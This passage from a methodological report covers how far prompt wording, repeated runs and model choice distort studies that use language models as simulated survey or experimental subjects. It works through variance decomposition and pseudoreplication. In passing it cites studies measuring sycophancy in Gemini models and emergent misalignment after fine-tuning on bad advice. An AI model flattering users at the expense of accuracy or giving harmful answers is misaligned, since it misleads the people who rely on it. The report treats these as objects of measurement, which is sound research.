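Schwager and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of who a persona is from the effect of how the prompt presents it. They took five personas from a public dataset and prepared five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire statement and the answer labels (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining these gives 3,125 prompts for each statement. They used 13 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights and read the probabilities of the five answers directly, so their figures include no variation from run-to-run sampling.

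One study measured the difference between two response distributions as how far, on average, probability would have to move along the five-point scale to turn one into the other. On a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire, prompts with the same persona and supposedly the same meaning differed by about half a scale point in the most consistent model and a full point in the least consistent. Changing the instruction or the answer labels usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the statement did.

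They then calculated how much of the variation each component explained, and from that the *artifact share*:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{variation explained by the four wording components}}{\text{variation explained by the four wording components and the persona}}$$

The share was above 50% for many statements, and still was for some statements in the 14-billion-weight models. On the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about traits such as narcissism, the typical statement had a share of 80–100% in most models.

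A persona has to explain as much of the variation as the four wording choices combined to bring the artifact share down to 50%. If all five components mattered equally, the share would be 80%. The Dark Triad result is bad whether the standard is 50% or 80%, since the persona there mattered no more than an average wording choice.

The personas may partly explain this result, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. One describes a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and DIY, which gives a model little basis for rating statements about manipulating people. Some of the "equivalent" rewordings are also loose. The original persona sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews, but one rewording mentions "financial struggles" and "economic pressure". These loose rewordings probably didn't inflate the result much, because the persona wordings were among the variants that moved the answers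 least. The largest shifts came from changes to instructions and labels, where it's hard to argue that the meaning changed.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, most of them large, to list uses for a plastic bottle, a standard creativity exercise. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each model. Software scored every response for originality, from 1 to 5, and for fluency, the number of ideas.

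*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, told seven models to act as someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. It presented each persona in three formats with the same content: a description in words, a set of 7-point ratings, and a paraphrase. Each combination had 50 runs. In each run, the model wrote about a day at work and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models then rated every story, including their own, on the observer's version of the questionnaire. Runs with no persona served as a control.

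| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency | ADHD, self-report | ADHD, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | – | – | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Prompt (the ten bottle prompts, or the three persona formats) | 36.4% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% | – | – |
| Repeated runs and anything unexplained | 10.6% | 33.7% | 6.8% | 7.2% |

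The first two columns come from Haase and colleagues and the last two from Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. A study that uses only one model has no variance between models. On average across the 12 models, about 82% of the remaining variance in originality was between prompts, compared with about 31% for fluency. Both scores come from the same responses to the same prompts, so how much the prompts seem to matter also depends on what is scored.

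### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers put into their prompt sets. Five of the ten plastic-bottle prompts used deliberate strategies, such as asking the model to avoid generic ideas or giving it a persona that began "You are the most creative person on the planet". Four others made small changes to the baseline, such as paraphrasing it or adding typing errors, and did about as well. If Haase and colleagues had used only the baseline and these four prompts, the prompt share for originality would presumably have been much smaller than 36%. None of the prompts asked for more ideas, which helps explain why the prompt share for fluency was only 4%.

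The 92% persona share in *Stable Personas* also follows from the design. The average questionnaire scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, and the variance of those averages is about 131. The variance within each persona averages about 8, so by the law of total variance the personas account for 131/139, or 94%, which is close to the published figure. If the three personas had averaged 17, 18.5 and 20, with the same spread within each, the persona share would have been about 15%. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues chose personas to span the scale, and the prompts described the symptoms that the questionnaire asks about. The high share therefore shows that the models followed the instructions, but not that personas in general outweigh wording.

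The 0.5% for wording also understates how much wording can matter for a single persona. The moderate persona averaged 15.1 when the prompt gave its symptoms as ratings, 21.1 when it described them in words, and 19.3 with the paraphrase. The gap between the first two is a sixth of the scale. For the high persona the order reversed, and the ratings gave the highest score. The statistical model in *Stable Personas* assumes each format has the same effect on every persona, so shifts in opposite directions largely cancel, and the rest is counted as unexplained variance. For the moderate persona alone, the three format averages have a variance of about 6.3, out of a total of about 15.9, so wording accounts for roughly 40%. Wording would therefore have been a serious problem in a study whose subjects all had moderate symptoms.

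The teams also varied different parts of the prompt and used different models. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues changed only how they presented the persona, which was among the less disruptive changes in Schwager and colleagues' experiment. They didn't vary the questionnaire instructions or answer labels, the parts that were most disruptive to change in that experiment. Schwager and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion weights, with reasoning switched off, and found that the persona had more influence in larger models. They don't claim that their results carry over to the large commercial models, and *Stable Personas*, which used several of these, suggests that a strong enough persona description dominates in them.

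Prompts affect the first term of the law as well as the second. One of the small changes to the plastic-bottle prompt told models to use no titles or colons. This was meant as a formatting change, but models that normally wrote "Title: description" used identical phrasings instead. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, and more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas appeared. Someone who had used only that prompt would have underestimated how varied the models' ideas can be, no matter how many runs they collected.

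### Can different prompts stand in for different people?

A researcher who uses simulated subjects could accept all of this and still defend varied prompts. People differ in background, mood and how they read a question, and a varied prompt set might reasonably imitate those differences. The between-prompt variance would then be what the researcher wants.

That is right only for the part of the variance that comes from the people the prompts describe. Suppose a study crosses two personas with two wordings of the same yes/no question. The chance of "yes" is 0.9 and 0.5 for the first persona under the two wordings, and 0.5 and 0.1 for the second (invented figures). The law of total variance, applied twice, gives three parts:

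| Part | Variance |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 0.17 |
| Wording, with the persona held constant | 0.04 |
| Persona, averaged over the wordings | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.25 |

A researcher who counts the four prompts as four people gets a between-prompt variance of 0.08 and attributes all of it to disagreement between individuals, although half of it comes from the wording. If the researcher had given the first persona only the first wording and the second persona only the second, the personas' chances of answering "yes" would have been 0.9 and 0.1. The between-person variance would then have appeared to be 0.16, four times the persona's real contribution, and the researcher could not have detected the error from the data.

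Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, show how much answers can vary when the described person stays the same. They asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, using 30 versions of an instruction to answer as a human being. The versions differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small phrases such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of the other 29 versions than it gave under the first. A researcher who counted the 30 versions as 30 participants would have reported a range of opinion on homosexuality, even though the prompts all described roughly the same average person.

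Across all the questions, Nguyen and Ahmad compared this kind of instability with the differences between models. They added the standard deviation across repeated runs to the standard deviation across the 30 versions, then divided by the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question. That count is somewhat pessimistic, because when two sources of noise are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, combine to 1.0 rather than 1.4. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a well-known map of national cultures, about as far as some countries are from each other. They call the choice of tone a "researcher's degree of freedom", meaning a decision that can change the result and that nobody outside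 the study can check unless the researcher reports the alternatives.

Schwager and colleagues point out that human survey respondents also change their answers when the order or format of the options changes, and that without a human comparison group they can't say how much more sensitive the models are. But an ordinary survey gives everyone the same wording, or assigns wordings at random, so researchers don't mistake the effect of wording for a difference between respondents. A simulation can avoid the same mistake by running every persona under every wording, though this takes many more queries.

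Schwager and colleagues suggest also averaging each persona's answers over all the wordings. In the invented example, this leaves chances of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two personas and removes the 0.04 that came from wording. The averages still depend on which wordings were used, and a third wording could change both. Schwager and colleagues have not yet compared such averages with the answers of real people.

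## Can repeated runs be counted as independent participants?

Fresh runs of one prompt are independent draws from a model's response distribution, but not from a population of individuals, because they all share the same weights and prompt. Much of the disagreement about sample sizes comes from confusing these two kinds of independence.

### Independence given the prompt

Two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't help anyone predict the other. They are *conditionally independent* if this holds for someone who already knows some further fact. For a language model, the further fact is the prompt, together with the weights and settings. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the answers from two fresh runs of prompt $x$, then

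$$P(Y_1, Y_2 \mid x) = P(Y_1 \mid x)\,P(Y_2 \mid x)$$

One run has no effect on the next, but the researcher doesn't know the prompt's answer probabilities and can only learn about them from the answers. Suppose half the prompts in a set have a 0.9 chance of producing "yes" and half have a 0.1 chance, and the researcher picks one at random. The first run has a 0.5 chance of returning "yes". If it does, there is a 0.9 chance that the prompt is one of those that usually produce "yes", so the chance that a second run of it returns "yes" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the researcher instead picks a new prompt at random for the second run, the chance stays at 0.5.

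Across a set of prompts, then, runs of the same prompt are correlated. The correlation equals the intraclass correlation, usually written $\rho$ (rho):

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-prompt variance and $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-prompt variance. Two runs of one prompt share only their prompt's average, so their covariance is the variance of the averages across prompts, $\sigma_b^2$. For the prompts in the example, $\rho$ is 0.64.

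People are not perfectly independent either. Pupils in the same class resemble each other, and researchers who survey whole classes correct for this using the same $\rho$. But a thousand randomly chosen adults share a language and a culture with the population they came from, so these similarities don't stop a researcher from generalising to that population. A thousand runs share a prompt that the researcher could have written differently, so their results may not generalise to other prompts.

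Lin says only that fresh runs "may be" conditionally independent, and independence can fail. If the provider updates the model halfway through data collection, early and late runs come from different distributions. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, recommends fixing the random seed so that others can reproduce the outputs, but a researcher who used the same seed for every run would mostly collect copies of one answer.

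### Pseudoreplication

An ecologist fertilises one pond, leaves another alone, and takes fifty water samples from each. The samples can show convincingly that the ponds differ, but not that the fertiliser caused the difference, because any two ponds differ somewhat and only one received fertiliser.

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake *pseudoreplication* in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means running a significance test when each treatment was applied to only one unit, even if the researcher took many samples from that unit, or counting dependent observations as independent in the test. Hurlbert checked 176 field experiments published since 1960 and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

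Researchers mistakenly count repeated runs of a language model as independent participants in two ways. A researcher might write one prompt describing a conservative and one describing a liberal, run each 500 times, and find a significant difference. This establishes a difference between those two prompts, but another pair of descriptions might produce a smaller difference or none, and more runs of the original pair can't rule this out. A researcher might also count 50 runs of each of 20 prompts as 1,000 independent cases.

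Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that worries about pseudoreplication rest on misunderstandings of statistics. The paper distinguishes the worry that samples close together in space or time are not independent from the worry that the sample doesn't match the scope of the hypothesis. This distinction is useful here even to someone who rejects the conclusion. The first worry largely doesn't apply to fresh runs, since no run can affect another, but the second does apply if the hypothesis concerns anything wider than the prompts in the study.

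### What a thousand runs are worth

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's average answer to a rating item across the many prompts that could be used to ask it. The researcher picks 20 of these prompts at random and runs each one 50 times. The prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4 (all figures invented).

The naive calculation treats the 1,000 answers as independent. Their total variance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.52/1000}$, or 0.023.

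The correct calculation starts from the prompts. The observed average for one prompt varies because prompts differ (0.36) and because 50 runs leave a little sampling noise (0.16/50 = 0.0032). The mean of $k$ such averages, with $n$ runs per prompt, has standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3632}{20}} = 0.135$$

This is nearly six times the naive figure. If the average rating is 3.5, the naive 95% interval runs from 3.46 to 3.54, and the correct one runs from about 3.22 to 3.78.

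The *design effect* is the factor by which the correct variance exceeds the naive one:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.36/0.52 = 0.69, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.69, or about 35. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. The 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 29.

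The 20 prompts yield 29 observations because each observation is defined as a single answer from its own prompt, with the full variance of 0.52. Averaging over 50 runs removes most of the sampling noise, so each prompt's average gives somewhat more information than one such answer.

Dividing the same budget differently changes the result far more than enlarging it does:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | Effective sample size |
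|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.135 | 29 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.134 | 29 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 265 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.600 | 1.4 |

Running each prompt ten times as often barely changes the correct standard error, because it shrinks only the within-prompt part, 0.0032. The naive formula is right when every run has its own randomly chosen prompt. It is least accurate with a single prompt, where the researcher sees only the within-prompt spread, calculates a standard error of 0.013, and cannot tell from the data that the true uncertainty is about 47 times larger. Lin gives this design as an example of the error, with 1,000 outputs at temperature 1.0 analysed as 1,000 participants.

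The problem remains even when $\rho$ is small. If the prompts' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1, $\rho$ would be 0.06, but with 50 runs per prompt the 1,000 runs would provide only as much information as about 260 independent ones. In the workflow paper, Lin accordingly tells researchers to plan sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of outputs.

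The naive figure of 0.023, which is too small for conclusions about prompts in general, is too large for a researcher who cares only about these 20 prompts. Every prompt of interest is in the study, so the differences between prompts add no uncertainty, and the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.013.

### Published examples

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in eight variants of Google's Gemini. Each variant answered 350 prompts under three conditions: no added instruction, a short instruction not to agree with false premises, and a longer reasoning procedure. Including some repeats, this produced 8,830 responses. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored them from 1 to 5 and was one of the eight variants.

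Keough treated the responses as independent in the tests, then calculated how much this overstated the precision of the results. Responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, this gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716, so the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings still hold. When Keough compared the three generations of Gemini within each prompt, the difference between them remained highly significant ($p \approx 10^{-53}$).

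This differs from the 20-prompt example because most of Keough's clusters consist of one prompt answered by different models under different instructions, with few repeated runs. The instructions alone changed the average score a lot (2.21 without any, 1.16 with the short one), and that variation lowers $\rho$ because it counts in the denominator. For repeated runs of one model under one instruction, the prompt's share would presumably be higher than 0.171. Even 1,716 may be too high. Keough wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had a language model write the rest from them, so many of the 350 prompts are probably variations on each other, but the calculation treats them as independent.

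Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by counting each question as one case, because answers to the same question are correlated. The study concerns models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice in one. One set of results contained 2,100 answers to 83 questions, and a judge model rated 27.7% of the answers as misaligned. Nadaf's 95% interval for that rate is 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given a narrower interval, 25.8% to 29.6%. The 2,100 answers therefore estimated the rate about as precisely as 170 independent answers would have.

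### Four ways to count

Some researchers treat each run as a new, naive participant. Strachan and colleagues took this view of their ChatGPT conversations, and it remains common. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three reasoning questions to 169 people, who answered in English, Hebrew or Russian. They ran each question 169 times on each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), matching the number of people in each language. They made every run a fresh query "to maintain independence between observations" and compared people and runs in the same statistical tests.

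Counting repeated runs as independent participants is sound for a narrow question, such as whether people and a model solve one particular puzzle at different rates. In a study by Grander and colleagues, 11 of 58 people and all 58 runs of Gemini solved an English logic puzzle. The people are a sample of human answers and the runs are a sample of Gemini's response distribution for that text, so a test of whether the two rates differ is valid. However, matching the number of runs to the number of people adds nothing, because the researchers could have collected 5,800 runs as easily as 58.

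The problem begins with their conclusions about languages. One question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, which GPT-4o answered correctly in 2 of 58 runs in English and 49 of 53 in Russian. Each language had only one translation of the question, so in Hurlbert's terms the treatment has no replication. The right answer also differs, since "no" is more common in English and "yes" in Russian. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0% in English and 100% in Russian. That can't be the whole explanation, because "no" is also right in Hebrew and GPT-4o gave it in 49 of 58 runs. Several questions per language, in several translations, would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of the question.

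A related position rests on the model's lack of memory. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in tests of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. They call trials from one model "intrinsically independent" because nothing carries over between them. Earlier trials do affect children, so studies of them have to deal with practice, boredom and fatigue, and often need a separate group for each condition, while the same model can be tested in every condition without these effects.

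Milička and colleagues ran 1,296 trials, each with a different combination of age, task, prompt, model and temperature, instead of repeating runs under the same conditions. They state that their confidence intervals hold only for the same model under identical conditions, because a slight change to the prompt can alter the results considerably.

Later the same year Milička wrote, apparently to the contrary, that runs of the same prompt are not independent trials, even at a high temperature, because they sample from the same distribution. This is statistically wrong, since repeated draws from one distribution are the textbook case of independent observations. The claim makes more sense as a warning that the runs describe only one prompt, when the researcher usually wants to know about more than that. Milička advises using personas and settings that are as diverse as possible. In Milička's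 view even these are not independent, but they let a researcher generalise to that model with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts.

A researcher can also count the model as a single participant measured many times. Medicine has a method for this, the *n-of-1 trial*, in which one patient alternates between treatments in random order and serves as their own comparison. Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021) explain in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* that such a trial directly estimates the treatment's effect on that individual. An ordinary trial estimates the average effect in a population, which may not hold for a particular patient.

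A model suits an n-of-1 trial better than a patient does. According to *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023), most n-of-1 trials try to make each period independent of the others, which requires a treatment that takes effect and wears off quickly. An instruction in a prompt takes effect at once and does not affect the next run. Counting the model as one participant also makes it clear that the results apply to that model, just as a study of one patient is clearly not a study of patients in general. To estimate an average effect in a population, Yang and colleagues combine a series of n-of-1 trials on different people. Here, that would mean repeating the experiment on different models.

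The idea that a model is one individual is questionable. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable over about four months of testing every two weeks, much as a person's would, but prompts that assigned the model a character could shift them. Milička separates the model from the characters it simulates and argues that any test measures a character. On that account, a model given fifty personas is neither one participant nor fifty independent ones.

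This leads to Lin's own position that a model is neither a person nor a population. A model is unlike a person because its average answer depends on which prompts the researcher happened to write, while the average of a person's repeated answers belongs to that person. It is unlike a population because its outputs all come from the same weights and training, so they don't vary independently as members of a population do. Lin doesn't offer a third statistical framework, but wants researchers to justify each assumption for their own study instead of borrowing it from research on people. This is less convenient than following a rule, but the reasoning is hard to dispute.

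These positions conflict less than they seem to because they suit different targets of inference. The last column uses the standard deviations from the 20-prompt example.

| Target of inference | One independent case | Position that fits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's answers to one exact prompt | A run | Each run is a naive participant | 0.057 with 50 runs |
| One model's answers to a fixed list of prompts | A run | Trials are independent because the model has no memory | 0.013 with 50 runs of each of 20 prompts |
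| One model's answers to prompts of a certain kind | A prompt | The model is one participant, measured on many occasions | 0.135 with 50 runs of each of 20 prompts |
| Language models in general, or people | A model, or a person | The model is neither a person nor a population | Impossible to calculate from one model's runs |

Counting runs as independent participants is legitimate in the first two rows. A study goes wrong when it takes its standard error from one row and its conclusion from a lower row. The report later covers how to calculate an appropriate standard error when a study combines model runs with human data.

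### The wisdom of crowds

In 1907 Francis Galton published 787 people's guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off, an error of less than 1%. Crowds can be this accurate because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel. An error that everyone shares remains, however large the crowd is.

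Aher and colleagues gave simulated people, each with a different name and title, five general-knowledge questions from an earlier study of 52 people and five of their own, such as the melting temperature of aluminium. With three of the newer models, including the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to each question from the human study was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most of the simulated people correctly answered that aluminium melts at 660 °C. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspect that it comes from the training that makes models more truthful, since the earlier models don't seem to show it.

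Lin also concludes that the simulated people behaved as one system of knowledge and lacked the independent errors a crowd needs. The experiment directly supports the part about shared knowledge. A different name in the prompt doesn't give a simulated person a different education, because they all answer from the same weights. The simulated children in Milička and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Even when playing a one-year-old, GPT-4 usually gave the correct answer about where a character would look for some chocolate, a test real children often fail at three.

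Agreement on correct answers can't show whether the runs also share errors, since people with encyclopaedias would also agree on the melting point of aluminium. Grander and colleagues' results are better evidence. In English, 56 of 58 runs of GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to the question about "yes" and "no", so a majority vote among 5,800 runs would almost certainly be wrong too. More runs bring the average closer to the model's typical answer, and if that answer is wrong, they only make it look more certain.

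How much this matters depends on the task. The names did make a consistent difference in Aher and colleagues' Ultimatum Game, which has no factually correct answer. Lin suggests that simulations may generalise better for tasks that depend on shared social conventions than for tasks that require people to vary independently.

### Are different models independent of each other?

Using several models helps to get more independent cases, but a set of models is not a random sample either. Milička points out that developers train their models on similar text, such as Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Newer models also learn partly from text written by older ones, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because nobody can reliably filter out machine-written text. Milička bases this argument on how developers build models and doesn't measure the resulting correlation.

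The design effect measures how much such a correlation would reduce the effective number of models. If the results of eight models had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), they would provide as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent models. Adding more models with that correlation could never raise the effective number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Models can also agree because they received the same instructions. In Keough's study, four models from three developers scored the same sample of responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5. All four almost never gave a 2 or a 4 (0.8% to 3.3% of their scores). The scoring instructions defined only 1, 3 and 5. Someone who counted the models as four independent judges might conclude that sycophancy comes in three grades.

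On other questions, models differ sharply. In Grander and colleagues' study, Claude and Gemini each solved the logic puzzle in all 53 Russian runs, while GPT-4o solved it in 24 of 53. The correlation between models therefore probably varies a good deal between questions, so a study of eight models could contain nearly eight independent cases on one question and little more than one on another.

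## Do simulated subjects differ from one another as people do?

People differ from one another, but each person is fairly consistent over time. Someone who associates the word "jealousy" with green today will probably choose a similar green next month, while someone else may choose dark red both times. Simulated subjects resemble a sample of people only if they also differ in this stable way. A study that collects one answer from each subject can't show whether they do, because the same spread of answers could come from subjects with different views or from identical subjects whose answers vary at random.

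### Asking every subject twice

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) separated these possibilities by collecting two answers to each question from every subject. They started from an earlier experiment in which people saw words such as "chalk" and "obligation" and chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with each word. Each person went through the words twice. *Internal variability* is how different one person's two choices for a word look, and *population variability* is how different two people's choices for it look on average.

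If everyone had the same associations and the same uncertainty about them, one person's two choices would differ as much as two different people's choices. If people have different associations, internal variability is lower than population variability, and human participants showed this pattern.

For numerical answers, the test follows from the same split of variance as before. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between subjects' average answers and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of one subject's repeated answers. The average squared difference between two answers is then

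$$\text{same subject: } 2\sigma_w^2 \qquad\qquad \text{different subjects: } 2(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_b^2)$$

The variance within subjects equals the total variance only when the variance between subjects, $\sigma_b^2$, is zero. One minus the ratio of within-subject to total variance is the intraclass correlation. When a researcher makes subjects by repeating one prompt in fresh runs, $\sigma_b^2$ is zero by construction. Two runs labelled "subject 7" have no more in common than one labelled "subject 7" and one labelled "subject 12".

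Murthy and colleagues' score for a word uses distances rather than squared differences:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of subjects and $\Delta E$ is the colour distance. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the distance from the line of equality on a graph of one measure against the other. People scored 15.82 on average.

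Murthy and colleagues created 150 simulated subjects for each model, asked each subject which colour code it most associated with each of 199 words, and took two samples per word. Some subjects had a persona with a randomly chosen race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others had the first sentence of an unrelated Wikipedia article before the question, or such a sentence with its words shuffled. A further set had no added text, and the researchers also ran this version at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

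No model reached the human score. Adding text to the prompt raised the score more than raising the temperature did, with regression coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093. Unless the score was rescaled first, both effects are tiny compared with 15.82. Unrelated and shuffled sentences also raised the score more than the personas did.

This weakens the case for personas. A sentence about a river or railway may push a subject's colour choices in a consistent direction and so make that subject differ from the others, but people's associations don't differ for that reason. The added diversity is a prompt artifact, as defined earlier. It would satisfy a researcher who only wanted more spread, but it is unrelated to who the subjects are supposed to be.

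The score ignores the sign of each difference, so it can be well above zero even when all the subjects are alike. Suppose the average distance between different subjects' choices is 30, and by chance half the subjects make two choices that are 10 apart while the other half make two that are 50 apart (invented figures). Every difference is then 20 and the score is about 14, although nobody has a stable association. Random scatter alone can therefore raise a model's score. The human result still holds, because people's internal variability was lower than their population variability across the words as a whole. The subjects with no added text are a useful baseline for models, since they can't differ in any stable way and their score must be noise.

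A second task showed more clearly that simulated subjects can disagree often without forming groups that hold different concepts. People and simulated subjects compared ten animals and ten US politicians, answering questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the subjects held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The models mostly scored well below this and showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Yet two simulated subjects picked at random agreed no more often than two people did, about half the time, and sometimes less.

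All ten models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and dated from 2023 and early 2024. Half had received *alignment* training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people or other models rate more highly. The aligned models were generally less diverse than their unaligned counterparts.

### How large the gap is

More recent models still vary less than people do, though the gap differs widely between models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning into one format and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Typical questions are how much one event caused another or what someone will do next. Each model was prompted as a participant in a cognitive science experiment and answered every question ten times. At temperature 1, the spread of GPT-5.2's answers to a question was 72% of the spread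 among people. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

The spread of a model's answers is a poor guide to how well the model matches the average person. On the text experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 ($R^2$ = 0.55) matched the average human answers about as well as GPT-5.2 did ($R^2$ = 0.51). Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in average human answers that the model's averages account for. Between two halves of the human sample, it was 0.93 after a correction for their smaller size. More runs wouldn't improve the match. Gemma 4 matched the human averages equally well after 5 runs and after 50.

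Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the distribution of human answers much better when asked to predict it than when it answered the questions repeatedly itself. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the distance between its ten runs and the human answers was typically 0.29 for text experiments. When Wu and colleagues instead asked it to predict how a group of people would answer, the distance was 0.11, compared with about 0.05 between two halves of the human sample. Ten runs give only a rough picture of a distribution, which inflates the first figure somewhat, but the prediction was closer in 91% of the text experiments. However, a prediction of people's answers does not supply any subjects.

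In some tasks the spread disappears altogether. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied how "even" and "only" change the meaning of a sentence. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not much of a baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests the opposite. They had 108 people rate the ability of the person in 60 such sentences from 1 to 5, then gave the sentences to Llama 3.3 70B, using four layouts of the rating scale and 20 runs for each combination at temperature 1.

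People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, while the model rated them 5 in all 2,400 runs. For the "even" sentences, people averaged 2.07 and the model 1.41, and the model's ratings again varied much less. A test of whether the two words mean different things would give the right answer with either set of ratings. But someone who had only the model's data would conclude that everybody understands "only" in the same way.

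Word association gives people more freedom, since any word is a valid answer. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) used 490 cue words from a large dataset in which about 100 people gave the first words that came to mind for each cue. It ran three open models 100 times per cue at temperature 1. People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers to a cue, while Mistral-7B gave 14.5, Llama-3.1-8B 6.8 and Qwen2.5-32B 1.4. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand", while Qwen gave that answer in all 100 runs.

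The largest of the three models therefore gave the least varied answers, which were also the most typical of people. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single prototypical person. A hundred copies of that person would probably give the most common human answer to each cue but miss nearly all the others.

Giving models facts about real people did not close the gap in a similar task. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used recordings of 106 people who had one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they could. They simulated each person once by telling the model that person's age, years of education and number of correct words. They tested 34 models in 45 configurations and compared word variety for the 21 configurations that reliably produced about the right number of words.

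The 106 people produced 476 different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model, produced 226 from almost the same total number of answers, and nearly all the other models produced fewer than 160. People also gave 201 words that nobody else in the sample said, compared with 73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models were often less varied. Anthropic's later Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 74 and 110 different words, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 73, about half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave more varied answers than GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. Reasoning before answering made the Claude models' answers less varied, while more reasoning made GPT-5.2's more varied. So researchers can't assume that using a newer model or turning reasoning on will produce variation closer to that of people.

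Qiu and colleagues also tried mixing models. For each of the 106 participants, they picked one model's list at random, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed samples averaged 179 different words and never had more than 214, so they were always less varied than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, because the models mostly use the same words. For an average pair of models, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, and among Anthropic's models it was 90%. At least for words beginning with F, these figures supply the measurement missing from Milička's argument that models with similar training data are not independent.

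### What temperature can and cannot do

Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy for answers that vary too little, but it doesn't make one subject different from another.

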